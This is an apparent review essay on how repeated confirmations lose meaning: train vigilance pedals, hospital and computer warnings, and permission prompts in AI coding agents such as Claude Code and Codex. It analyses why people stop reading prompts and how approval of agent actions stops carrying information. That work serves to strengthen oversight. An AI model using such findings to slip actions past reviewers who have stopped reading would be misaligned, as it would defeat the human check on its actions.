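# Habituation and rubber-stamping when people must keep renewing a machine's authorization

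## What a repeated confirmation is supposed to show

A vigilance device brakes a train unless the driver responds at intervals. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes the device on German Federal Railway locomotives, which the driver usually operates with a foot pedal. The driver holds the pedal down and must release it briefly at least once every 35 seconds. After 30 seconds without a release, a lamp lights. A horn also sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train brakes to a stop at 35 seconds. Keeping the foot off the pedal for more than 5 seconds also triggers the emergency brake. Each brief release starts a new cycle, so eight hours of continuous running require more than 800 releases.

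Similar arrangements exist in cars, in computers and in AI systems that act on a person's behalf, where the machine may continue only while somebody keeps confirming that it should. Each confirmation is a *renewal*, which lets the machine continue for a further period or take a further step. The pedal allows a further period, while a click that lets a program change one file allows a further step. Repetition is the difficulty with both, because a person may give the hundredth renewal much less thought than the first, though the two look exactly the same in any record.

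Designers must also decide what happens if no confirmation arrives. Under a *fail-closed default*, the machine stops or does not act. Under a *fail-open default*, it carries on. The vigilance device is fail-closed, so the train stops if its driver collapses. A hospital bedside monitor is fail-open in this sense, because the patient's treatment continues whether or not a nurse responds to the alarm. Fail-closed defaults suit machines that can stop safely, which an airliner in flight cannot do.

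*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. *Rubber-stamping* is approving something without examining it. Habituation can cause rubber-stamping, but people can also rubber-stamp the first request because they are in a hurry, trust the machine, or cannot understand what it proposes to do. Strictly speaking, the train driver cannot rubber-stamp, since the pedal presents nothing to examine.

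### Presence, attention and judgment

People take a confirmation as a sign of three different things: *presence*, meaning someone is there and able to respond; *attention*, meaning that person is alert and following the task; and *judgment*, meaning the person has assessed the request and decided it should go ahead.

A confirmation is evidence of presence, attention or judgment only to the extent that a person without that quality would probably have failed to respond. A driver who has left the cab cannot work the pedal, so a release is good evidence of presence. A drowsy driver can still work it, and Peter and colleagues recorded brain activity typical of light sleep between correct releases. A computer user who has not read a request can click "yes" as easily as one who has. When people would almost certainly respond either way, the response is almost no evidence of attention or judgment.

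Some devices give only weak evidence that a person is even present. The older "deadman" handle needed only steady pressure, which, as Peter and colleagues point out, a corpse or a heavy object could supply. Manchester trams had a similar safety device in May 2019, when a driver lost awareness for almost a minute, ran through a stop and passed a stop signal into the path of another tram, whose driver braked in time. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found in *Signal passed at stop and near miss, Deansgate-Castlefield tram stop, Manchester* (2020) that the driver's hand had kept enough pressure on the controller throughout. The device never reacted, because it was not designed to detect lost awareness. RAIB had already concluded, after investigating a fatal tram accident at Croydon in 2016, that the weight of an arm alone might supply enough pressure.

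*System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) reproduces a later European Union regulation that requires a train to warn its driver and then brake if it registers no action for a set time of between 5 and 60 seconds. The train must do the same if one unchanging action lasts too long, with an upper limit of 60 seconds, so the constant weight of a heavy object is not enough.

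American regulations call the vigilance device an *alerter* and make a larger claim for it. In the text that CustomsMobile reprints, its purpose is "to promote continuous, active locomotive engineer attentiveness". The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) fixes the interval by a formula:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ track speed in miles per hour

The formula gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Under the formula, the train covers two thirds of a mile between prompts, whatever its speed. The setting may differ from the formula's result by up to 10 seconds, and below 20 mph a separate range of 110 to 130 seconds applies.

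The alerter also counts ordinary driving as a response. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, moving the throttle, the brake handles, the horn or the bell can restart the timer, and at least three such resets must work at any time. A driver who is busy with the controls may therefore see few prompts. A throttle movement made to drive the train is also better evidence of attention than a pedal release made only because the device requires it, though a bored driver can still move the throttle slightly just to get another 40 seconds.

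Mok adapts a five-level scale of driver readiness from earlier railway research, which shows several states between presence and full attention. At the lowest level, the driver is asleep, incapacitated or dead. At the second, the driver is awake but drowsy; at the third, alert but not attending to the train; and at the fourth, attending to it while juggling other tasks. At the highest level, the driver is wholly occupied with driving. A pedal release helps to exclude the lowest level but gives little indication of which other level applies. Mok adds that pressing an acknowledgement button at intervals "easily becomes a routine gesture".

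Measuring attention itself takes different equipment. *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices* (Leach, 2025) describes a twelve-month British trial, at three train companies, of a cab camera that monitors drivers for microsleeps (involuntary sleeps of a few seconds) and for eyes turned away from the line. The camera requires no confirmation from the driver. It could show whether a driver was awake and looking ahead, but not whether the driver was exercising judgment, because a person can look straight at a request without thinking about it.

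### What an AI agent is and when it asks for permission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing answers. The OpenAI white paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* defines these as systems that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". A programmer might tell an agent to fix a software bug. The agent then reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, perhaps for hours.

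Settings determine when the agent has to stop for a person's approval. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In its usual configuration, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands freely inside its working folder, but stops when a task requires a network connection or changes outside that folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

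At each such stop the user sees a *permission prompt*, a request to allow one action by a program or AI agent. A sample in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four possible answers: yes, yes and don't ask again for commands of that form, yes and switch to automatic review, or no. Only the plain yes is a full renewal. "Don't ask again" turns one decision into a standing permission, which for a command of this kind Claude Code saves and applies in later sessions on the same project.

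Claude Code and Codex both block an action that needs approval if none arrives. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it denies any such action unless the user has arranged approval in advance. Codex users can hand approvals to an automatic reviewer, and if that reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

Interactive Claude Code sessions now start by default in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. The user is asked to approve actions again if that model blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same article puts manual review at "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they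 approve. The term covers both habituation and rubber-stamping without distinguishing between them.

### Six settings compared

Most of the evidence about confirmations that become automatic with repetition comes from settings older than AI agents, and these settings differ in important ways. Airline crews use *challenge-response* checklists, in which one pilot reads an item aloud and another checks it and answers. A *hands-on reminder* is a driver-assistance warning to hold or turn the steering wheel. The entries for hospitals, computers, cockpits and cars describe common practice, and individual products vary.

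| Setting | What prompts the person | How often | What follows silence | What people take the response to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train vigilance device | A timer, then a lamp or horn | At least every 35 seconds with the German pedal; every 40 seconds at 60 mph with an American alerter, if the driver touches no control | The train brakes (fail-closed) | Presence, and often attention |
| Hospital alarm | A patient's reading crosses a limit, or a sensor comes loose | Irregularly, and many times a shift on some wards | The alarm continues or repeats, and so does the treatment (fail-open) | Attention, and judgment about whether the patient needs help |
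| Computer permission dialog | A program requests access to data, a device or system settings | Irregularly, with long gaps | The program goes without the access (fail-closed) | Judgment |
| Cockpit checklist | A colleague reads out an item | At set stages of every flight | The colleague waits or repeats the item, and the aircraft flies on (fail-open) | Attention, and a real check of the item |
| Hands-on reminder | The car detects no hands on the wheel | After some seconds or minutes, depending on the model | Stronger warnings, after which many systems end the assistance or slow the car (fail-closed after a delay) | Presence, and by inference attention to the road |
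| AI agent approval | The agent's next action needs permission | Dozens or hundreds of times a day under manual review, by Anthropic's account | The action does not run (fail-closed) | Judgment |

As the work becomes more complicated, a confirmation is supposed to show more, but the response itself hardly changes. A driver lifts a foot, and a programmer presses a key. The keystroke is supposed to show that the programmer has formed an opinion about a command that may take minutes to understand.

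### Ignored warnings and reflexive approval

Suppose a nurse and a programmer have both stopped caring about a signal that comes too often. The easiest thing for the nurse is to ignore the alarm and carry on, since it does not hold up the task in hand. But the programmer's work stops until the agent gets an answer, so the easiest thing is to say yes.

Every later comparison between settings depends on whether the work continues when a person doesn't respond. People whose attention has worn out tend to ignore warnings if the work continues without them, and to approve by reflex if it would stop. A hospital's log therefore fills with late and missing responses, which at least alert a manager to a problem. An AI agent's log fills with quick and complete ones, so anyone who judged the programmer by response rate would rate them highly.

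A fail-closed default therefore protects against a person's absence far better than against their inattention. No work proceeds without a response, which gives the person a reason to respond regardless of whether the request is a good one.

Hospital alarms bear on renewals only indirectly. Hospital researchers use *alarm fatigue* to mean slower or missing responses by staff exposed to many *nonactionable alarms*, which are either false or true but require no intervention. Studies of alarm fatigue can show that many nonactionable alarms reduce attention, and perhaps how many it takes, but not how often the same nurses would have pressed "approve" if every alarm had stopped their work until they did.

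Hospital prescribing software offers a closer parallel, since a warning about a drug can hold up an order until the doctor deals with it. Browser warnings about unsafe websites work similarly. The usual measure in both cases is the *override rate*, the share of warnings that people proceed past. Overriding a warning is more like a reflexive yes than ignoring an alarm is, but it can also be correct, such as when the doctor knows that the patient tolerates the drug.

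The cockpit fits neither description neatly. An aircraft does not stop when a pilot fails to answer a checklist item, but a colleague is waiting for the answer and the flight has a schedule to keep. Social pressure can lead the pilot to say "checked" reflexively, even though no machine enforces a response.

### What each kind of study can show

No single method measures presence, attention and judgment together under ordinary working conditions. Theory gives reasons to expect a decline and predicts when it should be steep, but not how steep it is in a particular job. Laboratory work can measure bodily signs of attention from second to second, but under less realistic conditions. Peter and colleagues got clean recordings by leaving out the driving altogether, so they could not determine how often working drivers doze.

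Controlled experiments can measure judgment because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. This design measures the *catch rate*, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. Either fact could have changed how carefully they read.

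Usage records cover real work in enormous quantities, and they are easy to misread. What they show depends on the *base rate*, the share of all prompts or requests that are in fact harmful. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97%. A person who reads nothing and refuses 3 requests in every 100 at random also approves 97%. Anthropic reports the same rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. Because the two people have identical approval rates, telling them apart requires some independent knowledge of which requests were harmful.

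Observation and surveys can reveal habits that leave no trace in a log, such as a driver working the pedal without thinking about it. They rely on candour, though, and people are often reluctant to admit to sleeping at work. Accident investigations reconstruct single events in great detail, and good investigators state how confident they are in their findings. When RAIB calls a factor "probable", it means highly likely with a small doubt remaining, while "possible" means that some evidence supports the factor but the uncertainty is more significant. Because these cases are chosen when something has gone wrong, even a certain finding doesn't show how many similar lapses ended harmlessly.

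Designers want to know whether a change to the prompts improves what people do, and trials of remedies come closest to showing this. Such trials need a measurement from before the change. The British camera trial includes a month of silent monitoring, and Leach also plans to survey staff before and after. Trials also need a better outcome measure than the number of prompts, because a system that prompts people less often will record fewer careless answers even if nobody reads more carefully.

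## Theories of why repeated approval loses its meaning

Researchers have four theories that could explain why a programmer approves the hundredth request without reading it. The programmer may have stopped noticing the prompt (habituation), or the keystroke may have become so practised that it no longer takes thought (automatization). The programmer may also have stopped expecting danger after ninety-nine harmless requests (vigilance decline and the closely related low-prevalence effect), or may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that reading takes more time than it saves (rational neglect). All four can be true of the same person at the same time, but they lead to different predictions about what would bring that person's attention back.

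### Habituation

The single-celled pond organism *Stentor* contracts when touched, which interrupts its feeding. If harmless touches continue, it contracts less and goes back to feeding. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) uses this example to argue that habituation is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. An organism can't be sure whether a touch is a threat, and each mild touch is further evidence that it isn't.

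The standard description of habituation comes from two papers published in 1966 and 1970. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, brought it up to date, making substantial changes to only a few of the features and adding one about long-term effects. Several of the ten features that Gershman lists bear on permission prompts:

- More frequent stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery.
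- After a rest, the response returns at least partly.
- After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline comes more quickly.
- The decline is partly specific to the repeated stimulus, so a different one still gets a response. This distinguishes habituation from tired senses or muscles.
- A new stimulus, usually a strong one, revives the response to the old one (*dishabituation*). This revival also wears off with repetition.

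Habituation to a permission prompt weakens the user's tendency to look at it and read it, but not the key press. On this theory, a programmer who sees a prompt every minute will stop reading sooner than one who sees a prompt every hour. Both should read more carefully after a weekend off, though the improvement should fade sooner after each successive break. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting where it developed, so a programmer who ignores prompts at the office might read them on a client's premises.

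Spacing prompts out may help less than expected. Gershman discusses an experiment in which some subjects received frequent stimuli and others infrequent ones, before all took the same test. Those used to infrequent stimuli responded more weakly on the test. Responses had declined more steeply with frequent repetition but recovered sooner. A company that cuts its prompts from sixty an hour to six might therefore find that attention declines more slowly but takes longer to recover.

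Gershman's model puts the theory into a formula:

probability of responding = Φ((estimated intensity − danger threshold) ÷ uncertainty)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the estimated intensity is one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty is also one unit, the probability of responding is about 16%. If repetition halves the uncertainty but leaves the estimate unchanged, the probability falls to about 2%. An organism can therefore stop responding just because it has become more certain of the same estimate.

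### Automatization

Automatization makes a response easier, unlike habituation, which weakens it. If the same cue calls for the same action often enough, people start to perform the action without attention, as experienced drivers do when changing gear. Permission prompts are close to ideal for this kind of learning because they look alike and "yes" is nearly always the right answer. Operating the train driver's pedal becomes automatic in the same way, which may explain how the drivers in Peter and colleagues' recordings could release it correctly between spells of light sleep.

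Psychologists study lapses of attention with a task similar to repeated approval. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which participants respond to a stream of ordinary items and must hold back when a rare target appears. The typical mistake is to respond to the target, which is the same mistake a person makes when approving a harmful request.

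People can also respond before they have finished thinking. Some people who miss a rare target in a search experiment realise immediately that they pressed the wrong key, and they correct the error if the experiment allows it. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, gave participants a key for making these corrections. A programmer whose command runs as soon as it is approved cannot correct a mistaken approval before it takes effect.

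Automatization theory predicts that answers will get faster with practice and then stay fast. A weekend off should make little difference, because people don't lose a practised skill in two days. A new colour or a louder sound should not help much if the same key still works. Moving the button or requiring a different action should help, but only until the new movement becomes automatic.

### Long watches and rare targets

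In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, described by Hemmerich and colleagues, volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like a clock hand, against a plain white background and reported the occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, then more gradually.

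*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this vigilance decrement. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. The observer may lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, or may shift their *criterion* and demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Klein and Feltmate stress that the observer may also stop attending, by looking away or daydreaming. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which criterion shifts and lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than lost sensitivity did. If the same is true of people who approve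 requests, many could still recognise a dangerous command late in the day, provided they looked at it.

Mackworth's task resembles the work of a person who sits for hours watching an agent and pressing "yes" more closely than that of a programmer who is busy with something else when a prompt appears. For the programmer, the prompt is an interruption, much like Mackworth's telephone call.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. According to Kunar and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 displays, those rates mean 35 missed targets out of 500 in the common condition and 3 out of 10 in the rare one, so making targets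 fifty times rarer reduced the number missed only about twelvefold. By the same logic, a safer AI agent would make fewer harmful requests, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The journal article on these data, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports a logarithmic relationship between detection and frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by roughly the same amount.

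The usual explanation comes from a model by Wolfe and Van Wert, which Kunar and colleagues summarise. People who rarely find a target give up searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found one. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays about the same.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty participants searched for a letter T among Ls, which was present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence often added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. They conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of why people miss rare targets more often. Participants whose minds were wandering also took slightly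 longer to decide correctly that a display held no target, so a slow approval may not mean that the person reviewed the request carefully.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs among trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers, not only among volunteers. However, Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance may not decline over time when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because they care about the result. All these tasks involve finding something in an image, whereas a dangerous command is usually in plain view and the difficulty is understanding what it would do. The miss rates may therefore not apply to permission prompts, even if the general pattern does.

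### When reading costs more than it saves

Security experts often call computer users lazy for ignoring warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the users were behaving rationally, because following the advice would cost them more time than the attacks did. The same reasoning applies to a permission prompt. Reading it pays only if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *q* is the chance that reading would catch the harm, *L* is the loss if the request goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of reading. (Here *c* is a cost, not the catch rate it stood for earlier.)

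Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, reading catches 80% of harmful requests, and each one that gets through destroys two hours (7,200 seconds) of work. Reading a request then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 7,200 = 5.76 seconds. If each read takes 15 seconds, the programmer would spend more than four hours reading 1,000 requests to save an average of 96 minutes. A five-second skim that caught just as many harmful requests would save slightly more time than it took.

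Herley gives a similar example for a whole population. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that prevents it completely saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than one second a day.

The result changes when the loss falls on other people. Suppose the harmful command deletes files that ten people share, including the programmer, and each loses two hours. Reading now saves the group 57.6 seconds on average, but it still saves the programmer only 5.76. A 15-second read would therefore benefit the group but take the programmer more time than it saves them. If the programmer bears none of the loss, even a one-second read saves them nothing. Herley found this arrangement in online banking, where banks absorbed almost all the losses from fraud. American rules limited a customer's liability for most unauthorized transfers to $50 if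 the customer reported the loss within two days of discovering it.

In real work, this calculation is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, *L* is an average, and one disaster can dominate it. If 1 harmful request in 100 destroys 500 hours of work and the rest destroy two, reading is worth about 20 seconds, more than the 15 it takes. Second, people have to estimate *p* from experience. When 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, about six in ten people who answer 500 prompts will never have seen a harmful one. They could reasonably conclude that the danger is close to zero and be badly wrong.

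Rational neglect can occur without tiredness, and repetition matters only as a way of learning the odds. An alert person who already knew the odds might skip the first prompt. In practice, the theory overlaps with habituation as Gershman describes it, since both involve learning that a signal is usually harmless. Unlike habituation, though, rational neglect predicts that people will respond to any change in the odds, the loss or the effort of reading, even if the prompt looks the same.

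### Alarms that are nearly always false

A designer might try to make reading worthwhile by adding a detector that raises an alarm only when a request looks dangerous. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the detector catches 99% of hazardous requests but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 hazardous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the 5,094 alarms would be real, because harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

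A person who answers these alarms will see about 50 false ones for every real one, which is enough to cause habituation. But under the reading-cost inequality, ignoring them would be a mistake, because the chance of harm behind each alarm is now about 2% rather than 0.1%. With the same two-hour loss, it is worth spending up to about 112 seconds reading each one. If people approved such alarms carelessly, that would be evidence against rational neglect as the explanation, at least where the reader bears the loss.

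Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, and *reliance* is carrying on without checking when no warning appears. False alarms tend to weaken compliance, and missed hazards tend to weaken reliance. With the detector above, complying usually wastes effort, but relying on it is very safe, because only about 1 in 95,000 unflagged requests is hazardous.

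A programmer who dismisses every alarm may still assume that an action is safe if it raised none. If an agent stops for approval before every action, however, the programmer can't treat the absence of a prompt as a sign of safety, and the prompt gives no clue to whether a particular action is dangerous.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment with students, found some evidence that compliance and reliance are separate. The students judged a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, which was useful in some conditions and worthless in others. They partly adjusted to its quality but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. This is the opposite error to rubber-stamping, but neither error fits the picture of a rational user, who would calculate the odds correctly.

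### How much an approval tells an observer

A manager or auditor who was not present sees only that somebody approved a request. How much this tells them depends on a ratio:

informativeness = P(approve | safe) ÷ P(approve | harmful)

An observer can measure how informative an approval is by dividing the probability that the reviewer approves a safe request by the probability that the same reviewer approves a harmful one. If the ratio is 1, the reviewer approves both equally often and the observer learns nothing from the approval. A reviewer who approves 99% of safe requests and 20% of harmful ones has a ratio of 4.95. If the reviewer instead approves 90% of harmful requests, the ratio drops to 1.1 and the approval is barely informative. The ratio can fall below 1 if harmful requests are more persuasive than safe ones.

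The observer multiplies the ratio by the pre-review odds that the request was safe. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, those odds are 999 to 1. Approval by the reviewer with the 4.95 ratio raises them to about 4,945 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Most approved requests will be safe in either case, so a good outcome is weak evidence about the reviewer.

Wolfe's miss rates show how the ratio can fall when harmful requests are rare. A reviewer can approve at most 100% of safe requests, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the miss rate. A reviewer who misses 7% of harmful requests can reach a ratio of about 14, while one who misses 30% can reach only 3.3. Experiments on people who approve AI agents' actions provide the figures to calculate the ratio for permission prompts.

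### Tests that separate the explanations

An experimenter can change the prompt, raise the stakes or reduce the workload, and see whether attention returns. The theories predict different results.

| Explanation | New look for the prompt | Higher stakes for the reader | Less other work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention returns until the new look becomes familiar | Little change if the prompt looks the same | Little change if prompts keep coming at the same rate |
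| Automatization | Attention returns only if the old movement no longer works | Little change, unless the person deliberately slows down | Little change |
| Vigilance decline | A brief return, if the change is striking enough to act as an interruption | Uncertain | Attention returns if the person gets a real break |
| Low-prevalence effect | Little change | A partial return, as the person becomes readier to refuse | Little change while harmful requests stay rare |
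| Rational neglect | No change, unless reading becomes quicker or more revealing | Attention returns once reading pays | Attention returns if time becomes cheap enough |

Evidence on stakes is mixed. Kunar and colleagues asked volunteers with no medical training to look for rare cancers in mammograms. The half who first read a passage saying that such research might help save lives missed fewer cancers than the others, without raising more false alarms. Their sensitivity did not measurably improve, but they were more willing to report a cancer and slower to declare an image clear. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers in a letter search but not in the mammogram task. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that higher monetary rewards for rare targets improved detection, but when one target was better rewarded and another was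 more common, prevalence had the stronger effect.

These results seem to conflict with Mackworth's finding that urging people to concentrate did nothing, but Mackworth measured a decline over two hours, while Kunar and colleagues measured overall misses. A reason to care may also work better than an instruction to try harder. Neither experiment tested the more specific prediction of rational neglect, that people will read more when their own losses rise but not when only other people's do.

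One result counts against explaining workload effects simply as an attempt to save time. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly. If searchers missed targets only to save time, a forced delay should have helped, because they could no longer save time by stopping early. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it did not. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Trials that plant test items in reviewers' actual work apply the same idea.

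An experiment meant to test one theory can easily test another at the same time. A red border on high-risk requests changes both the prompt's appearance and what the reader believes about the stakes, so an experimenter needs to vary them separately. Similarly, removing harmless prompts reduces workload, but it also makes harmful requests a larger share of those that remain, which should improve detection even if workload stays the same.

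## Laboratory measurements of attention during repeated prompts

Researchers have recorded brain activity, eye movements and reaction times while people repeatedly answered or looked at the same prompts, because a log of button presses doesn't record what happens in a person's mind between presses. A German study of the train pedal and a series of American studies of computer warnings found that attention declined with repetition. A simulator study of American train drivers found no habituation, though its design made habituation hard to detect.

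### Light sleep between pedal releases

Peter and colleagues noted that drowsiness seemed fairly common on long night runs, yet the vigilance device almost never had to stop a train. They suspected that drivers could operate the pedal correctly while drifting in and out of light sleep.

To test this, the researchers needed to make people drowsy quickly but leave them able to use the pedal. They put each subject in a dark, silent chamber for 160 minutes with a real locomotive pedal, a simulator of the 35-second cycle and a real 85-decibel horn. Subjects first did a dummy task, trying to tell several uneventful videos apart. After that, their only job was to operate the pedal with their eyes closed.

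Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical rhythms as an electroencephalogram (EEG). A relaxed but awake brain produces many waves at 8 to 13 cycles per second. As a person gets drowsy, slower waves of about 3 to 7 cycles per second replace these, and light sleep adds short bursts called sleep spindles.

One subject's EEG contained long stretches of slow waves, down to the level of light sleep, yet the subject released the pedal at fairly steady intervals of well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. In another recording, a subject was in light sleep when the 30 seconds ran out. The sleep pattern continued through the lamp signal, which the subject could hardly have seen with closed eyes, and into the first moments of the horn. Fast waves then appeared, and the subject released the pedal.

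Much the same thing happened when there was no horn. Fast waves began shortly before the subject released the pedal spontaneously, and the slower waves of relaxed wakefulness peaked several seconds afterwards. Subjects therefore roused themselves briefly to release the pedal, rather than working it in their sleep, and often relaxed again. Peter and colleagues suggest that people learn to do this because the horn and the emergency brake are unpleasant.

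A pedal release is therefore good evidence that the driver was awake at that moment, but not that the driver will stay awake for the half minute it authorizes. At 60 mph, a train covers half a mile in that time. A somewhat shorter cycle might not help much, because the first subject was already releasing the pedal far more often than the device required.

The 1983 paper has serious limits. It presents sample recordings without counting how many subjects dozed or how often, and it leaves the statistics to a later study. The subjects also had no train to drive and nothing to look at, which must have made sleep more likely. Peter and colleagues left out driving because they could not have told whether subjects were treating it or the pedal as their main task. Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi (1989), in *Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations. Effects on safety*, studied the dead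 man's pedal during a monotonous simulated drive.

Earlier work by the German researchers suggests that a driving task would not have changed the basic result. They had people drive a car at night on monotonous roads while operating a simulated version of the device. Their driving got markedly worse and the EEG showed lowered alertness, but even untrained people kept operating the device satisfactorily. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, likewise reported that train drivers developed a spontaneous rhythm that let them operate the device correctly when their alertness was low.

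The group later compared twelve train drivers who knew the device with twelve truck drivers who did not. Nine of the train drivers fell into light sleep at least once, against four of the truck drivers. Yet only the truck drivers made errors that would have stopped a train, three in all. The train drivers also triggered fewer horn warnings relative to how often they dozed.

The two groups may have differed in other ways, but automatization theory would predict this result. People experienced with the pedal still fell asleep, but they seem to have learned to interrupt their sleep on schedule, which would make the pedal a worse test of alertness for them than for beginners.

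### A simulator study that found no habituation

In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, a study for the Federal Railroad Administration, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) looked for habituation to the American alerter. Nine locomotive engineers (train drivers) each drove a simulated freight train on a 300-mile route for four to six hours. The researchers treated the first engineer's session as a trial run and analysed the other eight. They also reviewed about 43 hours of video.

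To test for dishabituation, the researchers played unfamiliar tones at intervals along the route and asked the engineers to press a separate button whenever they heard one. If the engineers were habituating to the alerter, they should have responded to it more and more slowly until an unfamiliar tone restored their attention. Their last response to the alerter before a tone should have been slower than their first response to it after the tone.

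On average, engineers took longer to answer the first alerter after a tone (3.75 seconds) than the last one before it (3.52 seconds), but the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the eight engineers slowed down between tones and five got faster. None of them left the alerter unanswered long enough for it to brake the train.

Eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect. A larger sample might well have missed it too, because the engineers had so few repetitions between interruptions. Besides the planned tones, they heard reminders over the radio from a laptop, which were meant for the experimenter, and often responded as if these were part of the test. Counting both kinds of tone, the engineers made only about two of the analysed alerter responses between one tone and the next. By comparison, a 160-minute session in the German chamber required at least 274 pedal releases.

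Session length is a less convincing explanation, because six hours should be long enough for habituation to appear if the repetitions are frequent enough. The engineers' average of 17.5 years' experience may be a bigger problem, since any habituation to the alerter could have been complete long before the experiment.

Being watched probably also affected the engineers' attention. They drove a route that was new to them, under operating rules most of them did not normally use, while strangers observed them. Two engineers said the unfamiliar setting made them more attentive than usual, and Ozdemir and colleagues believe the same was true of most of the others.

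The choice of measurement also weakens the result. The simulator's alerter showed a silent five-second countdown on a screen before it made a sound. The average response took 3.66 seconds, so engineers typically pressed the button before they heard anything, and the study of auditory alerts mostly measured how quickly they noticed a visual one.

The American result is consistent with the German one. Peter and colleagues' subjects also answered in time, and their response times alone would have given little sign that some were dozing between releases. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the work on real locomotives, with engineers on their regular routes. The Federal Railroad Administration has also sponsored tests, in the same simulator, of systems that monitor the engineer's state directly.

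### Brain responses to computer warnings

Unlike the pedal, computer warnings contain something to read. An early study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. It found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply as people repeatedly saw the same security warnings. Images of ordinary software produced a similar but smaller decline.

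In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that the brain's response to a warning dropped dramatically at the second exposure and kept falling after that. People can't learn from one viewing how often a warning is justified, so the early drop can't be a reasoned response to the odds. It isn't necessarily a sign of neglect either, because the brain responds less to almost any picture it has seen before, including one the person understands perfectly well.

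Anderson and colleagues also tested a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. In two experiments, one using fMRI and one tracking mouse cursor movements, participants habituated to it substantially less than to a conventional warning. Related work with 25 people compared twelve ways of varying a warning. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle and making it zoom in.

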